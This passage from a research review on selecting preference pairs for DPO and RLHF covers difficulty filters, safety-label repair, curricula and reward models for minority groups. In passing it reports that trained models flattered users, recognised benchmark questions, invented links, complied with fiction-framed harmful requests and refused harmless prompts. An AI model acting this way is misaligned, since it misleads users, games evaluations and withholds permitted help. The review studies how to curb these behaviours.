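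Low-quality chosen responses do not seem to be the cause. The researchers tried picking the chosen response to difficult prompts from 20 samples instead of five, and tried taking it from a 70B model. Neither change clearly improved the results, and using the 70B model's responses for the hardest 40% of prompts reduced Tulu's length-adjusted win rate to 26.1%. Training on easy prompts before hard ones didn't help either.

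Reward scores are not comparable between prompts, so a low average score may not mean that a prompt is difficult. Filtering by average score could also harm safety. If a model often complies with dangerous requests and the reward model rightly gives those answers low scores, the filter will treat the requests as difficult and remove them, even though they are the prompts on which the model most needs training. This is an inference that the researchers did not test.

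### Pairs that help one model but not another

If difficulty depends on what a model can already do, the best training pairs should differ between models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that a pair that benefits one model may even harm another.

They estimate a pair's influence by comparing two gradients, which are the directions in which training would move the model's parameters:

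influence = (gradient of the loss on a validation set) · (gradient of the loss on the pair)

A high influence value means that training on the pair should lower the validation loss. The researchers divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the lowest third made the models worse on held-out pairs. The highest third helped at first, but then the models overfitted to a narrow set of preferences. The middle third gave steady improvement.

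Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1B model, so the researchers developed an approximation that takes five minutes. It keeps pairs with mid-range values on two scores, the DPO margin and the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set. Unlike Selective DPO, it therefore drops the easiest pairs as well as the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected 64% of the data beat its starting version on 84.0% of UltraFeedback test prompts, compared with 77.6% when trained on all the data. Training on only the dropped pairs still gave 64.3%, so for this model those pairs were less useful but not harmful overall.

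The evidence that a pair's value depends on the model being trained is mostly indirect. The method selected more similar sets for models from the same family than for models from different families, which shows that the scores differ between models but not that any particular pair does harm. Filtering with GPT-4's ratings, which don't depend on the model being trained, allows a more direct comparison. On AlpacaEval, this filter raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 78.4% to 81.1% and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged at about 64%. On Vicuna-Bench, another chat benchmark, it raised Llama's from 73.8% to 80.3% and lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. But a random subset of the same size also lowered Qwen's Vicuna-Bench score, to 58.9%, so part of the drop isn't due to GPT-4's choice of pairs.

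Gao and colleagues found that larger and smaller models agreed on which pairs were harder but benefited from different ones. When the researchers trained a 7B model using a 3B model's difficulty ranking, it improved, though slightly less than with its own ranking. Developers can therefore probably reuse a ranking from another model, but should decide for each model how much of the ranking to keep.

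### What the tests measured

The win rates in these studies are not comparable with one another, because the models had different opponents, judges and amounts of data. Only some of the studies say anything about safety:

| Study | Data kept | Language models trained | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Easiest half of UltraFeedback | 7–9B in the main tests | None |
| Deng and colleagues | 2,000 to 6,000 pairs with large margins | 3–14B | Harmlessness and helpfulness combined in one HH-RLHF score |
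| Qi and colleagues | 10% with the smallest signed margins | 8B | RewardBench safety scores, for reward models only |
| Xiao and colleagues | All but the hardest 30% or 50% of prompts | 7–8B | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Middle 52–64% | 0.4–8B | None in the main tests |

None of the results described here compares groups of annotators or users. Djuhera and colleagues had a model label the safety of every sample they analysed, but their 14 benchmarks do not measure refusals or harmful answers. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code.

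A combined score for HH-RLHF cannot show whether a model became safer, because better answers to ordinary requests can offset worse refusals. AlpacaEval is even less suited to this, since it measures general helpfulness. Xiao and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval to decide how much data to keep, as do Gao and colleagues. A developer who follows that advice will keep the pairs that make a model more helpful in general, even if they make its refusals worse.

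A loss filter could harm minority judgments more than refusals, because it discards the labels of the smallest minorities first. BeeS would probably discard them too, since it lowers a pair's score if either source of margins contradicts the label. No one seems to have measured how many sincere minority judgments such filters remove.

### Selection and scarce kinds of data

Selective DPO has already damaged one ability that chat benchmarks hardly test. Gao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

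| Model | DPO, all pairs | Selective DPO, easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

All four scores fell, and Mistral's fell by half even as its AlpacaEval win rate more than doubled. The researchers give two reasons for Mistral's drop. Mathematics pairs tend to be difficult, so selection removed many of them, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test's strict format did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. A small change in the cut-off can therefore determine whether a model keeps an ability, and a developer would not notice this loss without running the mathematics test.

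Something similar could happen to safety. The invented dataset from the test for over-representation has 1,000 safety pairs among 10,000, and 350 of its 2,000 difficult pairs concern safety. Dropping all the difficult pairs leaves 650 safety pairs among 8,000, so their share falls only from 10% to 8%. But if 100 of the original safety pairs teach the model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, and 80 of those are difficult, only 20 would remain. They would make up 3% of the safety pairs instead of 10%, and the model might learn to refuse too much.

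Keeping only the difficult pairs would cause the opposite problem. In the same example, careful annotators found label errors in 200 of the 350 difficult safety pairs, so 57% of the safety pairs used for training would be mislabeled, compared with only 9% of the other difficult pairs. Keeping only the easy pairs or only the difficult ones can therefore improve the dataset as a whole while making its safety data worse.

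Research on classification shows that selecting training examples can distort the balance between classes. In the hate-speech data that Du and colleagues used, hard-to-learn examples were disproportionately hateful, so a filter that kept only easy examples would presumably lose many of the posts the classifier is supposed to detect. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that common selection methods can leave an image classifier much less accurate on some classes than on others. Their remedy trains a model briefly to measure its error rate on each class, gives classes with higher error rates a larger quota, and picks examples at random within each class. This improved accuracy on the worst classes but modestly lowered average accuracy.

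Quotas of this kind are harder to apply to preference pairs. An image dataset lists the class of every image, but a preference dataset usually doesn't record whether a pair tests a refusal, a harmless request that looks dangerous, or a judgment on which groups disagree. Someone would have to label the pairs by category before applying a quota.

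## Repairing the data for safety and minority judgments

A filter that drops every difficult pair removes wrong labels, but it also removes correct labels that the model has yet to learn and sincere judgments that few annotators share. These cases need different repairs. Developers can look for wrong labels directly, save hard but correct pairs until the model can learn them, and give minority judgments more weight or a separate reward model. The evidence is uneven, since most of the safety experiments used small models and several experiments on minority judgments used simulated people.

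### Finding wrong safety labels

A high loss shows that a label conflicts with a model's prediction, but not what the conflict is about. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for conflicts that concern safety:

1. They train a reward model on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, another safety dataset.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's internal activity. This is a small network that re-describes each internal state with a few features from a long list, here 64 out of 16,384. Many such features have a recognisable meaning.
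3. They find the features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, and keep 32 that GPT-4o rates as strongly related to safety. Features more active in chosen responses count as safe, and those more active in rejected responses count as unsafe.
4. They score every pair, drop the pairs with the lowest scores, and train a new reward model on the rest.

The score compares the two responses:

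safety of a response = (activity of safe features − activity of unsafe features) / number of tokens

score of a pair = safety of the chosen response − safety of the rejected response

If the chosen response has a safety score of 0.2 and the rejected one −0.3, the pair scores 0.5. With the labels swapped, it would score −0.5 and be among the first pairs removed.

Shi and colleagues tested the new reward models on RewardBench's safety pairs:

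| Share of pairs dropped | 1B model, lowest scores | 1B model, random | 3B model, lowest scores | 3B model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| 4% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 95.8% | 94.1% |

Dropping 4% of the training pairs worked best. The researchers think that deleting more starts to remove rare boundary cases that the model would have learned from. The gains are small. The 1B model's improvement at 4% amounts to about 14 of the benchmark's 740 safety pairs, and deleting 10% of the training pairs at random lowered its score by about a point.

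A second experiment gives stronger evidence that high-scoring pairs affect what the model learns. When the researchers flipped the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, about 500 pairs, the 1B model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. Flipping the same number of randomly chosen pairs didn't lower it. Accuracy on ordinary chat pairs hardly changed in either case. A few hundred pairs can therefore determine much of what a reward model learns about safety, and a developer who tracks only chat quality wouldn't notice if those pairs were mislabeled.

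A low score is a reason to read a pair, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The features come from a reward model trained on the same labels, so a sincere judgment that contradicts the usual pattern will also score low. The features' meanings are also imprecise. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as marking harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature is more active in chosen responses and so counts as safe. It may be responding to refusals that name the harm.

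### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Some harmful pairs are easy to learn, so a search for unlearned pairs will miss them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to find them before training. They run every pair through the starting model, use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active, and group features that tend to occur together. If a group is more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, DPO should strengthen it. Developers can also make this comparison for one kind of prompt at a time. This separates chosen responses that refuse dangerous requests, which are desirable, from those that refuse harmless requests for advice, which would teach over-refusal.

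The researchers tested this on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs used to train the Olmo models. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed after DPO. For behaviours tied to one kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%. Such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

Dolci weakened refusals, as predicted. In many of the pairs responsible for this, the user presents a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. Bhalla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the models complied with more harmful requests after DPO than before. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement.

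Deleting the responsible pairs stops the model from learning from them, but cannot teach it to refuse more than it did before. Reward shaping can. It changes the reward during training to

new reward = old reward − λ × (how strongly the response shows the unwanted trait)

and reversing the sign rewards a trait such as refusing harmful requests. This was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It requires access to the model's internals and some trial and error to set λ.

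Narrow behaviours were harder to repair. DPO on Dolci also taught Llama-3.1-8B to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, to write an odd genre of fan fiction, to recognise benchmark questions, and to invent links to resources on sensitive topics. The best repair reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction pairs did not remove the behaviour. The researchers found many more examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, and filtering preference pairs cannot undo what the model learned there.

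Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the company's own work and presents it as part of a product, so independent tests would be valuable. The researchers did run a good check of the main claim. When they planted mentions of goblins in 5% of the training data, the model brought up goblins in about half of its answers, and their repairs greatly reduced this.

### Saving hard pairs for later

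If a label is correct but the model can't yet learn from it, reordering the training data may work better than deleting the pair. Kumar and colleagues cleaned PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF for a method based on this idea, Staged-Competence.

They measure difficulty by what the model does before safety training. The model answers each prompt, and a small text-comparison model measures how similar its answer is to the two responses in the pair:

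margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, the margin is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard. Unlike held-out loss, the margin reflects the model's behavior before training, not what it can learn from other pairs.

Training then has three stages. The researchers sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal buckets, one per stage. Within a stage, the model trains on a growing pool that starts with the bucket's easiest pairs. After t of T steps, the pool contains this share of the bucket:

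c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀² )

With a starting value c₀ of 0.1, the pool covers 51% of the bucket after a quarter of the steps, 71% after half and all of it at the end. At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. This resets every reward margin to zero, so each pair in the next bucket starts with a push of 0.5. Updating the reference model can also reduce its bias towards rejected responses, as Chen and colleagues suggested.

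The researchers compared versions of the method on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using three sets of harmful prompts that differ from the training data. The figures below are averages over all nine combinations:

| Training on the cleaned pairs | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| New reference model for each stage, random order within stages | 19.1% |
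| Growing pool, one stage | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence (growing pool and new reference models) | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence cut the harmful response rate by an average of 13.6 points, with a drop of about 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 8 points for each of the other two models. The average success rate of five kinds of deliberate attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed near zero, and scores for general knowledge and common sense changed by about 3 points at most. The method helped most with the types of harmful request that were rare in training, where the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%.

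With 75% of the pairs, Staged-Competence matched or beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them, for both models tested. With 50%, it still did better for Llama-3-8B but worse for Qwen3-8B. These subsets were sampled at random from each bucket, so they kept the full data's proportion of hard pairs. Staged-Competence needs no more training steps than ordinary DPO, and its only extra requirement is an answer from the model to each prompt. Selective DPO, which discards the hard half of the pairs, first trains six extra models.

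The results do not refute the case for discarding hard pairs. Kumar and colleagues had already cleaned their data, so most of the remaining hard pairs probably had correct labels. With uncleaned data, the last stage of training could contain a high share of wrong labels, and no later training would correct what the model learned from them.

Staged-Competence also partly discards hard pairs. If each batch is a uniform sample from the pool and c₀ is close to zero, a pair that is a fraction d of the way through its bucket, from easiest to hardest, gets 2(1 − d) times the average amount of training. The easiest tenth of each bucket gets about 1.9 times the average, and the hardest tenth gets about 0.1 times. Some of the improvement may come from this weighting rather than the order. Training on the pairs in random order with these weights would separate the two explanations.

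### Medium-difficulty prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, difficulty is measured for each prompt instead of each pair of responses, and training seems to work best on prompts of medium difficulty. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A grader model rewards them for assessing the request's safety, avoiding harmful content, reaching an answer consistent with their reasoning, and being useful. A prompt's difficulty is one minus the average reward over several attempts.

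Prompts below a minimum difficulty are dropped, because a model that already succeeds on almost every attempt has little left to learn from them. The researchers then sample the remaining prompts with probability proportional to

exp( −(d − d*)² / (2s²) )

where d is the prompt's difficulty, d* is the target difficulty for that model, and s sets how quickly the probability falls away from the target. If d* is 0.5 and s is 0.15, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.8 is about 14% as likely to enter the training set as one at 0.5. At 0.95 the figure is about 1%. A few harder prompts therefore remain, which Sun and colleagues consider essential for stable training.

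Training converged on the selected prompts but not on randomly chosen ones. This comparison used the total reward during training, so it does not show how much selection contributed to the final model's safety. The full method made models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters much safer. It also worked on a model with 671 billion parameters, where training used 1,024 processors.

Even so, choosing suitable harmful prompts did not teach a model when to answer. A 7B base model refused under 5% of the harmless prompts on three tests. After training without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 48%. Adding such requests to the training data lowered this to 22%, while the average safety score fell from 99% to 96%.

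### Quotas and weights for groups

For minority judgments, the simplest repair is a quota that fixes each group's share of the training data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show how much the shares can matter. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on different mixtures:

| Ratio of annotators | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
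|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Compared with a ratio of 10 to 1, equal shares raised the smaller group's accuracy by 28 points and lowered the larger group's by 5. But a quota can't satisfy two groups that want opposite responses to the same prompt. If 80% of votes favour one response, the best reward margin is 1.39. Equal quotas would reduce it to zero, so the model would score both responses equally.

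Giving each group a weight inversely proportional to its size has a similar effect, but does nothing when groups are equally large and one is harder to learn. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, therefore base the weights on results. Their objective is to find the model that minimises

the highest DPO loss of any group

At each training update, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.7. With η at 1, the second group's weight rises to 57% after one update and, if the losses stay the same, to 95% after ten.

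The researchers tested a version based on IPO with Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. Every training pair needed a group label, and the prompt also named the group the model should answer for. The chosen answer was always the most popular one in the country, so the test did not cover minority views within each country.

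The method can also put more weight on loss that training cannot reduce. If members of one group split 60/40 among themselves, their average loss cannot fall below 0.67, while the minimum for a group that splits 90/10 is 0.33. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to the more divided group even after the model had learned its preferences as well as possible. It would shift weight to noisy labels in the same way.

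### Serving the worst-off group without group labels

MaxMin-RLHF needs a record of which annotator made each choice, but no demographic labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. Each model then trains on its own annotators' data, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, this sorted all the annotators correctly within four rounds.

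Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model that maximises

(the lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the reference model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model to raise it. The researchers compared the results with ordinary RLHF on three pairs of simulated groups. These are average win rates against the starting model:

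| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ratio of 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, ratio of 1 to 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 12 points better for the second group than a single reward model trained on 10-to-1 data. However, its training data was apparently balanced, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, which it beat by 4 points. A quota may therefore account for most of the benefit, though each figure is based on only 150 comparisons and has a standard error of about 4 points.

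Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't make them comparable. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but could make that group look well served. Developers would first have to put the scores on a common scale, which means deciding how much each group's dissatisfaction counts. The method also requires a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025) criticises it for needing several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and for unstable training when the groups' aims compete.

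### Reward models for individual people

A reward model that knows whose preference it is predicting can give the same pair opposite orders for different people. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), everyone shares a set of learned features, and each person has their own weights:

score for a person = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Suppose the features measure detail and caution. Response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for caution, while response B scores 1 and 3. A person who weights detail at 0.5 and caution at 0.1 gives A a total of 1.6 and B a total of 0.8. Someone with the reverse weights prefers B by the same margin. The model can estimate a new user's weights after they rank only a few dozen pairs.

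Few public datasets allow this. According to *PEARL* (2026), HH-RLHF does not record who labelled which pair, and PRISM is the only public dataset with everything needed to test one kind of personalised system: lasting user identities, facts about each user, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. *EXACT* (2026) reports that even PRISM has only about 20 comparisons per person. Separate reward models for ten of its users averaged between 50% and 59% accuracy, depending on the base model, so some did no better than guessing.

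Personalisation alone does not remove the majority's advantage, because people with common preferences still supply most of the training signal. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PAFO* on two datasets, one of which, Personal-LLM, has simulated users. Their method first trains a reward model on everyone, then makes a specialist copy for each minority group. A single final model learns to match the specialist's margins on pairs from that specialist's group. The method needs group labels only during training, but the final model still uses each person's identity and past choices.

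| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting by group | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO did best for minorities on both datasets, but reweighting came within 2 points. PAFO's clearer advantage is on DSP, where reweighting lowered the majority's score by over 2 points and PAFO barely lowered it.

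Results on PRISM look more even. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into groups with similar preferences. Its accuracy was 65.3% over all the test data and 65.2% when every group counted equally, so large groups had no overall advantage. The model was still wrong about a third of the time.

The most realistic test so far found little benefit from adapting to individuals. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they had rated responses for PRISM. Each person talked to several versions of Llama-3.1-8B without knowing which was which. One had trained with DPO on everyone's pooled preferences. Another had also learned a vector for each person, using the loss

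α × (DPO loss with the person's own vector) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic vector)

People preferred both the personal and the pooled fine-tuned models to the original model, and to a model that received a description of the user in its prompt. But the personal version did only marginally better than the pooled one. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the model more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The average over 530 people could hide larger gains from the personal version for those with unusual tastes. Still, the result suggests collecting preferences from a wider range of people before building a model of each person.

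The methods differ most in the information they require:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Quota or group weights | Group of each annotator | Nothing |
| Group-robust optimisation | Group of each annotator | Group of the user |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Identity of each annotator | Nothing |
| Shared reward features | Identity of each annotator | A few dozen choices by the user |
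| PAFO | Identity, past choices and group | Identity and past choices |

Distributional reward models need none of this, but they show only that people disagree about a response, not who holds which view.

### What selection cannot do

Selecting from existing data cannot supply judgments that nobody made, so they have to be collected. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF compare two unsafe responses, and selecting among those pairs cannot teach a model that refusing is better. A quota also cannot add a group that is missing from the data. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples in the UK and US and ran separate studies in 33 other countries, yet they report that participants were still disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. If a dataset has only 40 pairs from a group, the remedy is to collect more, because giving those pairs 50 times the weight makes the model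 memorise them.

It also can't decide between conflicting values. Gârbacea draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but with them too, no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. Majority voting favours large groups, equal quotas favour small ones, and MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to whichever group is least satisfied, even if what it wants is harmful. A developer who picks one of these methods has made a political choice and should explain it.

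Finally, selecting training pairs cannot teach a model distinctions it is unable to represent. A model that confuses acetaminophen with acetomorphine needs more knowledge or capacity, not a different order of pairs. Staged-Competence lowered harmful responses by only 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 13 points for the 4B model and 29 for the 8B. This small improvement is not evidence that the 1.7B model lacked capacity, because it was already fairly safe after ordinary DPO and had little room to improve.

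### An audit before deleting difficult pairs

With modest resources, a developer can check what a filter would remove. The following procedure combines tests from the research above, although nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure.

1. **Sort the pairs by what they can teach.** Use a model, with human spot checks, to separate pairs with one safe and one unsafe response from those with two safe or two unsafe ones. Mark harmless requests that look dangerous as a separate category, and record annotators' identities and groups where available.
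2. **Measure difficulty on held-out pairs.** Average the loss over several models that did not train on the pair. Then compare the share of difficult pairs in each category and group. A high share shows where a filter would cut deepest.
3. **Have people judge a sample again.** Draw 100 difficult and 100 easy pairs at random from each category. Ask the original annotators to choose again without seeing their first answers, and ask at least two other people, allowing ties. With four categories and three judges, this takes 2,400 judgments. A sample of 100 estimates an error rate to within about 10 percentage points.
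4. **Treat each cause separately.** Correct or drop labels that their own annotators reverse, and drop near-ties. Keep correct but hard pairs for later in training. Where annotators stand by opposing choices, keep all the votes and decide openly which policy the model should follow.
5. **Train small trial models before committing.** Compare the full data, the proposed filter, and the same filter with a minimum number of pairs from each category. Test refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and reward accuracy for each group of annotators, as well as the usual win rate. Repeat with different random seeds, because differences of a point or two are often noise.
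6. **Set the cut-off by the worst result, and keep the deleted pairs.** If a filter raises the win rate but makes refusals or one group's accuracy clearly worse, restore pairs in that category until the loss disappears. A larger model may later be able to learn the pairs that this one could not.
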